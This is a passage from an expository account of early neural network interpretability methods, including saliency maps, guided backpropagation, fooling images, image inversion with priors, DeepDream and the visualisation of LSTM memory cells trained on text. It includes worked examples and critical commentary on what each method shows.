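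With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to a single best pattern. The group attributed this to the greater variety of larger patches. A patch of that size has 400 values, while a colour photograph for the 2012 ImageNet network has 154,587, so there was little reason to expect one clear picture per unit in that network.

### Class images

Simonyan and colleagues, at Oxford, applied the method to a network much like the 2012 one. Because it had learned from labels, its last layer had one unit for each category, and they knew which unit to maximise to get a picture of, say, an ostrich. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty and looked for the image I that maximises

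S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

S_c is the score of category c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear classifier with weights w, the resulting image is w/(2λ), again a scaled copy of the weights. The search started from an image of zeros, which corresponds to the average training image because the network receives images with that average subtracted. The group added the average back at the end.

They maximised the score because, as noted earlier, the softmax probability can also rise when other scores fall. The gradient makes this explicit:

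∂ log P_c/∂I = ∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂I.

The second term pushes the image away from whatever other categories currently seem likely. Suppose there are two categories, each with a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the image changes so that the second score falls to −2, the probability of the first rises to 0.98, although its own score has not changed. When the group tried maximising the probability, the results were "not visually prominent".

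The class images contained recognisable parts, such as dogs' faces, foxes' ears and cup handles. These parts often appeared several times without forming a whole animal or object.

### Saliency maps

The same paper used the gradient to ask which pixels of a given photograph matter for a given category. The method relies on the linear approximation described earlier, which near a photograph I₀ is:

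S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. In the two-pixel network described earlier, with S = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), the score at (1, 1) is 4 and w is (6, −2). If the first pixel rises to 1.1, the estimated score is 4 + 0.6 = 4.6, which matches the true score. If it falls to 0, the estimate is 4 − 6 = −2, but the true score is 0 because the ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs.

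To make a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of w for the three colour channels at each pixel and kept the largest. They averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. Each version needs only one backward pass, so a map takes very little time. The absolute value discards the sign, so the two pixels in the example get saliencies of 6 and 2, and the map doesn't show that brightening the second one lowers the score.

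The map ranks pixels by how little one has to change them to alter the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-ranked pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet competition, where entrants had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they combined it with segmentation by colour. They used the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours, and the 30 per cent with the lowest as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then divided the image into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object region. They repeated this for each of the network's five most probable categories.

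The Oxford network had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. The winner was trained on boxes drawn by people, whereas the Oxford network was trained only on category labels. The Oxford group's entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0 per cent on the same data.

The gradient of a network trained only to name objects therefore carries information about where they are, but it is hard to say how much. Some of the error came from wrong labels rather than bad boxes, since the network's top-5 error for labels alone was 17.7 per cent on the validation images. But the colour segmentation also helped locate the objects, and objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre. The group did not report results for a box of fixed size in the middle of every image, which would have been a useful comparison.

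### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet and the gradient treat convolutions and max pooling in the same way and differ only at ReLUs. The gradient keeps the backward signal where the ReLU's input on the forward pass was positive, while the deconvnet keeps it where the backward signal itself is positive.

A group in Freiburg then combined the two rules. In guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, the signal passes only where X and R are both positive. For a ReLU layer with four units, the three rules might give:

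| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way up (X) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above (R) | −1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Units 2 and 4 were off for this image, so a tiny change in their inputs would have no effect and their gradient is zero. The deconvnet still passes back values of 4 and 5 for them. Unit 1 was on and was lowering the target unit's activation. Its gradient is −1, which the other two methods set to zero. Guided backpropagation keeps only the value for unit 3, which was on and was raising the target's activation.

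Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, which makes the pictures cleaner, but the result is no longer a gradient and can even have the wrong sign. Suppose one positive pixel x feeds two ReLU units, each computing max(0, x), and the score is twice the first minus three times the second. The score is −x, so brightening the pixel lowers the score, and the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the −3 and gives +2, which suggests that brightening the pixel would raise the score.

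Springenberg and colleagues needed a new visualisation method because their network had no pooling, and the deconvnet did not produce sharp, recognisable pictures of the network's higher layers. They had replaced every pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2 and found that accuracy did not suffer. On ImageNet, the network's first guess was wrong for 41.2 per cent of the validation images, compared with 40.7 per cent for the 2012 network, which had six times as many weights.

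The switches are the deconvnet's only source of information about the photograph, because its ReLU rule uses only the signal from above and not the forward pass. Without switches, the picture for a given unit is the same for every photograph, apart from its position and strength. In the lowest layers, a single pattern describes a unit well, and the Freiburg group got clear pictures for the first three layers without switches. A higher unit responds to many different arrangements of pixels, and no single picture represents them all, so the method needs information about which arrangement is present. Guided backpropagation gets that information from the record of which ReLUs were on.

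To compare the methods directly, the group replaced the trained network's strides with 2 × 2 max pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. The network had been trained without pooling, which might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so the group repeated the comparison on a network trained with it. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures, as judged by eye. Later researchers tested whether such pictures depend on what the network has learned or mainly redraw the photograph.

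### High confidence in unrecognisable images

The search for a synthesised image starts without a photograph, so the result doesn't redraw one. But the search can end up far from anything a person would recognise, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015) mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm makes random changes to images and keeps the image that the network has so far given the highest probability for each category. One version changed each pixel independently. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that the network classified as a digit with at least 99.99 per cent probability. For a network trained on ImageNet, the median probability over the 1,000 categories was only 21.6 per cent after 20,000 rounds,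 although images for 45 categories had reached 99 per cent.

In another version, a small function computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, a method that favours symmetry and repetition. The median probability for ImageNet then reached 88.1 per cent after 5,000 rounds, compared with 60.3 per cent for the top category on real validation photographs. Gradient ascent on the probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with probabilities of 99.99 per cent.

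The patterned images contained features of the classes they were made for. The one for "starfish" had orange on blue, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated the same element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the probability the network gave to the class often fell slightly. They inferred that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

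Some of the images also fooled other networks. When the group trained two copies of the ImageNet network from different random weights, images evolved on one received the same top label from the other 64 per cent of the time. The figure was about 20 per cent between networks of different designs. The group also tried adding fooling images to the training set as a separate category. This cut the median confidence for new fooling images on the ImageNet network to 11.7 per cent, but the digit network could still be fooled after fifteen rounds of retraining. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable computer-drawn pictures into the fooling category, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing style.

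The group's main explanation is that a classifier must divide all possible inputs among its categories, but its training examples cover only a tiny part of those inputs. The region assigned to "starfish" can therefore extend far beyond anything that looks like a starfish. The softmax also has no category for "none of these".

The search had worked, since an image of static that scores 99.99 per cent does give the output a high value, and this matters to anyone who relies on the classifier. But researchers could learn little from such an image about how the network handles photographs. To learn more, they had to restrict the search to images that look like photographs, which meant specifying what photographs look like.

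### What a prior adds to the picture

Such an assumption about natural images is called a prior. Most of the methods that followed maximise

a(x) − R(x),

or something close to it, where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. Where a pixel has a strong effect on the unit, both terms influence its final value. Where it has none, R alone decides.

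For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and a unit's activation equals the first, x₁, regardless of the second, x₂. With a penalty of (x₁² + x₂²)/6 for large values, the best image is (3, 0), which correctly leaves the second pixel blank. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so we might add a penalty of (x₁ − x₂)²/6 for differences between them. The best image is now (2, 1). It looks more like a piece of a photograph, but the brightness of the second pixel comes entirely from the prior.

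The more of a picture the prior supplies, the less of it is evidence about the network. But if two units give different pictures under the same prior and from the same starting image, the difference must come from the network, though what the pictures have in common may come from the prior.

### Reconstructing an image from a layer's output

Priors had a large role in inversion, which applies to a whole layer instead of one unit. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recorded all the values a photograph produced in one layer, then started from random noise and searched for an image that produced nearly the same values. The differences between the photograph and a successful reconstruction have little effect on the layer's values.

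Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties: one that keeps pixel values within a normal range, and a form of total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a single row of pixels, the version they settled on adds up the squared differences, so a sharp edge from 0 to 4 gives a penalty of 16, while a gradual rise through 1, 2 and 3 gives a penalty of 4. Standard total variation adds up the absolute differences, which gives 4 in both cases. They chose the squares because the standard version left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, but squaring also blurs real edges.

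They measured how far the values of the reconstruction were from those of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs. For a close copy of the 2012 network, averaged over 100 photographs, the errors depended on the weight given to smoothness:

| Weight on smoothness | First convolution | Fifth convolution | Final class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
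| 5 | 20.2% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 25.7% | 8.5% |

In all three layers the weakest prior gave the closest match. Mahendran and Vedaldi still used the strongest one from the fifth convolution upwards because its images were easier to interpret, and they acknowledged that this sacrificed some accuracy. When they made the prior much weaker, the inversions were still very accurate but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

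With the chosen settings, reconstructions from every convolutional layer looked close to the photograph, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained pieces of the scene in new arrangements. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from the last layers produced several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes, so the exact number and position of the birds have little effect on these layers. Different starting points gave different reconstructions, partly for this reason and partly because this kind of search can stop at different local solutions.

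Inversion must recover the layout of the image from the layer's values alone, whereas a deconvnet also uses switches. In the 2012 network, each graphics processor held half of the early feature maps. Although nobody had designed the halves to differ, reconstructions from one contained mostly broad areas of colour, and those from the other contained mostly fine detail in light and dark.

A second paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), argued directly for priors on the grounds that networks process natural images, so there is "comparatively little interest" in how they behave on anything else. This is reasonable when studying what a layer retains from a photograph, but less so when studying deliberately misleading inputs, which need not look natural.

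Another approach was to train a second network to do the inversion. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), the second network receives a layer's values and outputs an image, and it is trained to make that image as close as possible to the original photograph. The network learns a prior from its training photographs, so nobody has to specify one. It is also fast, taking about 5 milliseconds per image. However, if a layer gives the same values for a pixel of brightness 0 and one of brightness 10, and both are equally common, the network minimises its average squared error by outputting 5, a value that neither photograph had. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) reports this drift towards the mean in such reconstructions, and describes total variation as a weaker but relatively unbiased prior.

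### Blur, clipping and the Deep Visualization Toolbox

Two of the researchers who had published the fooling images, Yosinski and Clune, suspected that earlier priors had simply been too weak. With three colleagues they published *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), which returned to single units and set out four remedies. After each step up the gradient, the program modified the image slightly:

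- It shrank all values towards zero, so that a few extreme pixels could not dominate.
- It blurred the image, to suppress fine, high-contrast patterns.
- It set the faintest pixels to zero.
- It set to zero the pixels that contributed least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

The blur counteracted the tendency of gradient ascent to fill images with fine texture. Yosinski and colleagues offered a tentative explanation for this tendency. First-layer filters for broad patterns respond much more strongly to photographs than those for fine patterns, with average activations of 90 for the five broadest edge filters and 5.4 for the five finest. For both kinds to influence the second layer, the weights from the fine filters probably have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those larger weights, so the gradient changes fine detail the most.

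The group tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave good-looking, recognisable images of different kinds. For the "gorilla" unit, one combination gave soft, broad shapes, another fine detail, and another a few sparse outlines on an empty background. The unit was the same each time, so these differences in style came from the settings. The group said a viewer could guess the category from a set of such images in nearly every case, but reported no test with viewers.

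Even so, some features of the images can't have come from the settings. Images for one beetle category contained structures more than 100 pixels long, and neither blurring nor clipping contains any information about beetles. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network's weights encode more of an object's overall form than the fooling images had suggested. They thought the weights encoded a jaguar's four legs to some extent, as well as its spots.

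The software they released, the Deep Visualization Toolbox, showed synthesised images next to deconvnet pictures and the nine strongest training images for each feature map. It also displayed every activation live as a user moved in front of a webcam. The live display revealed responses that could not be seen in the nine strongest images. For one fifth-layer map, those nine were all human faces, but the map also responded to a cat and to lions. Another map responded most to dogs' faces, but its live activations showed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket. There were no flowers in its nine strongest images or their deconvnet pictures, but traces of them appeared in the synthesised images.

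### DeepDream and other searches that start from photographs

In June 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google published images made by a related procedure, which became known as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already responds to, so a patch that faintly resembles an eye can turn into a vivid eye. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this caricaturisation and express it as maximising a weighted sum of activations, where each unit's weight is its activation for the original photograph. If three units have activations of 5, 1 and 0 for that photograph, the procedure maximises five times the first unit's activation plus the second's, and the third has zero weight.

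The results show which patterns a layer can detect, and lower layers detect simpler ones. They don't show that the network classified the photograph as containing eyes, because the search amplifies responses that may have been too weak to affect the label. The Google group also contributed jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before every step. This makes the pictures crisper, and Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted it.

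Photographs also provided the starting point for a method aimed at a different problem. A unit may respond to several quite different things. The "bell pepper" unit has to respond to red peppers and green ones, and a search for one best image may mix the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, made a separate image for each kind of input, or facet:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category and record the values each one produces in the seventh layer.
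2. Reduce these to points on a plane, with similar photographs close together, and divide the points into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Start activation maximisation from that average instead of from random pixels.

The pepper unit now gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. The "movie theater" unit gave rows of seats in one picture and a lit façade at night in another. The colours were more natural and the scenes more coherent than before. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from this that networks do learn the global structure and context of objects, contrary to what they had inferred from the fooling images.

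The search started from a blurred average of 15 photographs, which already contained colours and a layout. For "milk can", the average included a brown area at the bottom, which the search turned into a table. Without that starting image, the can had no setting. The group also tried spending more of the search on the middle of the image, which gave fewer repeated fragments and often a single object in the centre. This means a centred object in these images is not evidence that the network learned to favour centred objects.

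The more convincing cases are those in which the final image showed something different from the starting image. One cluster of photographs that strongly activated the "ostrich" unit showed mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the search that began from their average still produced ostriches. Another search began from an average of stuffed peppers and produced whole ones. For one sixth-layer unit, the search produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, even when it began from human faces or cars. The photographs that activated this unit most strongly included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether it responded to underwater scenes, to round outlines like goggles, or to some mixture that only makes sense together with other units.

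A strong prior can work against the unit that the picture is meant to represent. The network classified some of the "grocery store" images first as "custard apple" or "fig" and second as "grocery store". That may be reasonable, since real photographs of grocery stores often show rows of fruit, but it means that these images are no longer the ones that most favour "grocery store" over all other classes.

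### Searching through a learned image generator

The strongest prior of the period was another neural network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a generator, a network that had learned from photographs to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code y instead of the pixels to maximise a(G(y)), the unit's activation on the generated image G(y), usually with a penalty on extreme codes. Backpropagation runs from the unit to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

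The search is no longer likely to produce static, because the generator rarely makes any. The images are far more realistic than those made with blurring or total variation, and the paper presents them as easy to interpret. Their realism reveals little about the classifier, because fur, shadows and sensible backgrounds can all come from the generator. The classifier guides the choice among the images that the generator can make, so comparing two units is still informative when both searches use the same generator.

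The generator also limits the search, which may never reach an image unlike the training photographs, such as a strange texture, even if the unit responds most to it. And if the generator nearly always produces the sea behind a lighthouse, the sea will appear in the picture for the "lighthouse" unit whether or not it affects that unit. Covering the sea and measuring the activation again would show whether it does.

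## Single memory cells in a text-reading LSTM, 2015

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford visualised recurrent networks by printing a passage of real text and colouring each character according to the value of one memory cell at that point. For a few cells, the colour changed at quotation marks, brackets or line breaks, as if the cells had been programmed to keep track of them. Because the method synthesises nothing, its pictures don't depend on a prior or a generator, as synthesised images of a unit always do.

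### Clusters and counters before 2015

Researchers had studied hidden states since the late 1980s, in small networks trained on artificial sequences. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of rules that produces strings by moving between a fixed number of states. When they grouped the hidden states by similarity, the groups reflected a string's whole path through the grammar, as far as it mattered for predicting what came next.

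Their network followed a design by the cognitive scientist Elman, who applied the same kind of analysis to something closer to language. Elman (1990) wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. A network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word over six passes through the resulting 27,354 words. Each word was encoded as a vector with a single 1, so the input did not indicate that "cat" and "mouse" had anything in common.

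Elman then froze the weights, ran the words through again, and averaged the hidden vectors for each word. Clustering the 29 averages separated nouns from verbs. Within the nouns, it separated animate from inanimate things, and within the animate ones, humans from animals.

In a footnote, Elman gives a reason for caution that he credits to Tony Plate. A hidden vector depends on the preceding words as well as the current one. Nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same words, so their average vectors will be similar for that reason alone. Even a network with random, untrained weights could show some of this grouping. Running the same analysis on such a network would show how much of the tree came from learning.

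In another experiment, Elman had a network predict the next letter in a stream of sentences with no spaces between the words. The error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so it gave a fair indication of where words began. The network was a small character-level language model with 20 hidden units, trained on 4,963 letters of text.

Clustering treats the hidden vector as a whole, so it doesn't show what any one component does. Single components are easier to study in an LSTM, because each memory cell carries its own value from step to step. Gers and Schmidhuber plotted these values around 2000, for networks trained on strings like aaabbb and aaabbbccc, in which every letter must occur equally often. To predict where aaabbb ends, a network has to count. A single cell can do this if it rises by a fixed amount at every a and falls by the same amount at every b, because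 the string ends when the cell is back at zero. Strings like aaabbbccc belong to a harder class, the context-sensitive languages. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that LSTM variants were the first recurrent networks to learn one.

Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) did the work most similar to the Stanford study. According to Karpathy and colleagues, the pair studied how character-level language models closed parentheses and on what time scales the models operated.

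In 2015, researchers first found single cells with a clear function in LSTMs trained on real text. With an artificial language, the researcher knows in advance that the network must count, because it can't solve the task any other way. A novel, however, contains thousands of regularities, most of them local, and a network can reach a fairly low loss without keeping track of quotations.

### The texts and the networks

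Karpathy's group chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. *War and Peace* has 3,258,246 characters, nearly all plain English. The Linux kernel's source code has 6,206,996 characters and is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks. The group shuffled the kernel's files and joined them into one. They did not use the Penn Treebank or a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, both common in other research, because both mix ordinary language with markup. They set aside about 300,000 characters of each chosen text for testing.

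"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" compares plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Each type was trained with one, two or three layers and in four sizes, labelled 64, 128, 256 and 512 after the number of cells in a one-layer LSTM. Deeper networks had fewer cells per layer to keep the number of weights roughly equal within each size, at about 1.3 million for the largest.

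The published cells come from the best LSTM for each text. Going by test loss, the best one for *War and Peace* had three layers of 241 cells (723 in all), and the best one for the kernel had two layers of 310 (620 in all). The handful of cells in the paper were therefore selected from more than 1,300.

During training, the program split the text into 100 parallel streams and processed them in blocks of 100 characters. It carried the network's state from one block to the next but sent errors back only within a block. Because the blocks didn't overlap, an error could travel back at most 100 steps, and many travelled much less. If a closing quotation mark comes 60 characters after the opening one, the two fall in the same block for only 40 of the 100 possible starting positions.

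### Colouring text by the value of a cell

To make a picture, the researcher runs a passage through the trained network and records c for one cell after each character. The colour of each character shows tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. The output gate multiplies tanh(c) to produce the cell's entry in the hidden state.

Only the changes in a cell's colour carry information, so it doesn't matter which colour the cell has inside a quotation. If we reverse the sign of the weights and bias that produce the cell's candidate, and of every weight that multiplies its entry in the hidden state, the two colours change places and the network makes exactly the same predictions.

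The tanh also hides differences between large values. It turns 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, so a cell that counted from 3 up to 10 would hardly change colour. The rest of the network also receives the cell's value only after the tanh, so large values are hard to distinguish there too.

The group noticed that tanh(c) was often close to 0.76 or −0.76. The candidate g stays between −1 and 1, so an empty cell can reach at most 1 or −1 in one step, and tanh(1) is about 0.76. They doubled the amount that a cell could take in. Training then reached a loss of 2.0 after about 700 iterations instead of 900, but the final performance was the same.

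*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), a blog post of 21 May 2015, had already shown pictures of this type. It first coloured text by single values of the hidden state, h = o × tanh(c), using a network trained on Wikipedia. Pictures of h and pictures of the cell state c can differ a great deal. If a cell has c = 2 and its output gate o is at 0.05, tanh(c) is 0.96 but h is only 0.05, so a picture of h would make it look as if the network had lost information it still held. The advantage of a picture of h is that it shows what the other parts of the network receive at that moment.

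Four of the hidden-state units in the post seemed to have a recognisable role:

- One was active inside web addresses and inactive outside them.
- One was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link in Wikipedia's source text. It came on only after the second opening bracket, so something else in the network had to record that there had already been a first.
- One changed steadily from the beginning of such a link to its end, which could help the network judge how soon the link should close.
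- One dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www".

### The cells in the two LSTMs

In the *War and Peace* network, one cell tracked the position in the line. Its value was high at the start of a line and fell with every character until the next line break. The file breaks its lines about every 70 characters, so the distance from the last break can help the network predict the next one.

At least two mechanisms can make an LSTM cell decline in this way. With a forget gate of 0.98 and nothing added to the cell, a value of 1 shrinks to 0.24 over 70 characters. With a forget gate of 1 and a contribution of −0.02 at each character, it falls linearly from 1 to −0.4. The first cell loses a fixed share of its value at each character, while the second loses a fixed amount and so actually counts characters. To tell which mechanism is at work, we would need the gate values for that cell, which the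 group did not publish.

Another cell was on inside quotations and off outside them. In the kernel network, one cell was on inside comments and strings (quoted text in the code). Another was on inside the parentheses after "if", which contain the condition for running the next piece of code. This cell has to combine two facts from earlier in the line, that the word before the parenthesis was "if" and that the parenthesis is still open.

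Another cell became more active as the code became more deeply indented. Again, more than one mechanism could explain this. In C, curly brackets mark the beginning and end of a block, and programmers indent the lines in between. The cell's activation could rise at each opening bracket and fall at each closing one, which requires memory for the whole length of the block. Or the cell could measure the white space at the start of each line and hold the result until the line ended. The two mechanisms would look alike in well-formatted code but differ in code with the indentation removed, so feeding such code to the network would have been a simple test.

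### A bracket cell built by hand

Working out the weights for a simple cell makes clear what training had to find. Take a cell that should be on between "(" and ")". Let p be 1 when the current character is "(" and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 when it is ")" and 0 otherwise. The cell can ignore the previous hidden state altogether:

- input gate: i = σ(10p − 5)
- forget gate: f = σ(5 − 10q)
- candidate: g = tanh(5p)

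Since σ(5) is 0.993 and σ(−5) is 0.007, the opening bracket opens the input gate, the closing bracket shuts the forget gate, and every other character leaves the cell almost as it was. Starting from c = 0, the text "a(bc)d" gives:

| Character | Input gate i | Forget gate f | Candidate g | New value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.99 |
| b | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.99 |
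| c | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.98 |
| ) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.01 |
| d | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.01 |

The values of c round to 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A coloured picture would show "(bc" in one shade and the rest in another.

This cell fails on nested brackets. In "a(b(c)d)e", the first closing bracket empties it, so it is off at d, which is still inside the outer pair. The cell can handle nesting if each closing bracket subtracts 1 and leaves the forget gate open. Its values are then about 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, and it counts depth as a cell for aaabbb counts letters. An if-condition in real code often contains further parentheses, so a cell that stays on to the end of the condition needs a similar mechanism or help from other cells.

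The forget gate is essential to the simple version because a novel fed in as one long sequence is a continuous stream. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) pointed out in *Learning to Forget* that without a forget gate, the memory could grow on such a stream until the network broke down.

Karpathy's group found a hint that a one-layer LSTM trained on Linux kernel code handled different brackets in similar ways. For each gate, they plotted the characters on a plane, placing those with similar weights into the gate close together. All the brackets except the curly ones clustered for the forget gate, so they had similar effects on what the network erased. For the other gates, the brackets were spread out. Digits also clustered, and their effects on the gates were among the weakest of any characters.

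### Why quotation marks are harder than brackets

The *War and Peace* file uses the same straight quotation mark for opening and closing, so a cell whose gates depend only on the current character can't track whether the text is inside a quotation. Such a cell has the same forget gate f and the same new contribution b = i × g at every quotation mark. c must go from 0 to 1 at the opening mark, so b = 1, and from 1 to 0 at the closing mark, so f + b = 0. That would require f = −1, but a gate can't be negative.

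The gates must therefore also depend on the previous hidden state. One solution uses the cell's own entry in it, h. Let u be 1 at a quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, keep the output gate open, and set:

- input gate: i = σ(10u − 20h − 5)
- forget gate: f = σ(5 − 10u)
- candidate: g = tanh(5u)

Every quotation mark now clears the cell's old value. At an opening mark, h is 0, so the input gate is σ(5), or 0.993, and the cell stores a new value. A few characters later, h is about 0.75. If the closing mark comes then, the input gate is σ(−10), practically zero, so almost nothing replaces the cleared value.

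In this design the output gate has to stay open throughout the quotation, because the gates receive the cell's value only through h. Some LSTMs, though not Karpathy's, have "peephole" connections that carry the cell's value directly to its gates. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002) found in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* that an LSTM with these connections could learn to distinguish signals 50 steps apart from signals 49 steps apart.

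The network could also tell opening and closing quotation marks apart by the character before them. An opening mark usually follows a space or a line break, and a closing mark usually follows a comma, a full stop or other punctuation. If the hidden state records the previous character, the input gate can open at a quotation mark after a space and stay shut at one after a comma, whatever the cell held before. One missing mark therefore does not disrupt everything that follows.

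Both designs give the same colours on most pages of a novel. They would differ on a speech that runs over several paragraphs, because English printers traditionally put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end of the speech. At the second opening mark, the first design would switch off and the second would stay on. Karpathy's group did not report how their cell behaved in such a case, so we know what it tracked in the published passage but not how it worked.

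### Holding a value for 230 characters

In the published example, the quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although errors were propagated back no more than 100 characters during training. The group had expected critics to argue that an LSTM could represent such a cell in principle but that training with truncated gradients would never find it. The long quotation was their best evidence against that objection.

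They suggested that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then worked on longer ones too. This is plausible because neither design above depends on how long a quotation has lasted. A cell that keeps its value from the 20th character to the 21st will also keep it from the 120th to the 121st, as long as the value has not faded.

The truncation also affects learning to store a value differently from learning to keep it. If a quotation opens in one block and closes in the next, the error at the closing mark can't train the network to store a value at the opening one. But a value already stored is carried into the second block with the copied state. The gradient of the loss with respect to the forget gate at a given step is the gradient with respect to c at that step times the previous value of c, which can be nonzero even if it dates from an earlier block. Long quotations can therefore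 help train the forget gate to keep a value, once shorter ones have trained the input gate to store it.

How long the value lasts depends on how close the forget gate stays to 1. If nothing new comes in, the share that remains after n steps is f multiplied by itself n times:

| Forget gate | Left after 100 characters | Left after 230 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.00000000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
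| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Even a forget gate of 0.99 leaves only a tenth of the cell's value after 230 characters. The hand-built quote cell has a forget gate of 0.993, and its value drops to 0.21 over the same distance. If the closing mark comes then, h is so low that the input gate opens to 0.70, and the cell fills up again when it should empty. It would then be on outside quotations and off inside them until another error reversed this.

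A cell can also hold a value by refreshing it at every step, even if its forget gate is further below 1. With f at 0.9, a cell stays at 1 if the input gate and the candidate together add 0.1 at each step. They can do this only inside quotations by depending on the hidden state, which reflects whether the cell is on. The 230-character quotation is good evidence that the network retained something for that long, but either mechanism could have been responsible.

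### How often the gates were open or shut

The group also collected statistics on all the gates as the networks processed the test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They plotted each gate as a point whose coordinates were the fractions of time it spent in these two states. A gate that worked like a switch would have fractions that added up to nearly 1, and a gate that usually stayed between the two thresholds would lie near the origin.

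Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time. The group described their cells as perfect integrators, meaning that they add up whatever comes in and lose nothing. In the version for a 2016 workshop they wrote "nearly perfect", which is safer but still claims more than the statistic can support. A gate counts as right-saturated whenever its value is above 0.9, so a gate that always stood at 0.91 would appear at the same place on the plot as one that always stood at 0.999. Over 100 characters, the first would keep less than a ten-thousandth of a value, while the second would keep 90 per cent.

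Averaging over time can also hide rare but important events. A good quote cell has its forget gate near 1 at nearly every character and near 0 at closing marks. If closing marks make up one character in a hundred, the gate is right-saturated 99 per cent of the time. On the plot, it would appear in almost the same place as a gate that never resets its cell.

No forget gate was left-saturated all the time. Such a gate would erase its cell at every step, so the cell would depend on the past only through the hidden state. No output gate passed its cell on to the hidden state all the time and, according to the workshop version, none blocked its cell permanently. This fits the idea that cells hold information the rest of the network needs only at certain moments.

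The group was surprised to find that gates in the first layer were diffuse and seldom saturated in either direction, while many gates in the second and third layers behaved almost like switches. They saw this in all the models, including the GRUs, and wrote that they struggled to explain it.

The workshop version gives more detail on the GRUs. A GRU has no separate memory. At each step an update gate z mixes the old state with a new candidate, keeping a share of 1 − z of the old. In the first layer z was rarely below 0.1, which the group took as a sign that the layer hardly used its previous state, but z could still be 0.3, for example, which would keep 70 per cent of the state from one character to the next. The figures rule out long memory in most of these units, because if z is always at least 0.1, no more than about 12 per cent of the old state is carried over directly after 20 steps.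 The units could still have a memory of several characters, which is enough to span a short word.

### How much the coloured passages prove

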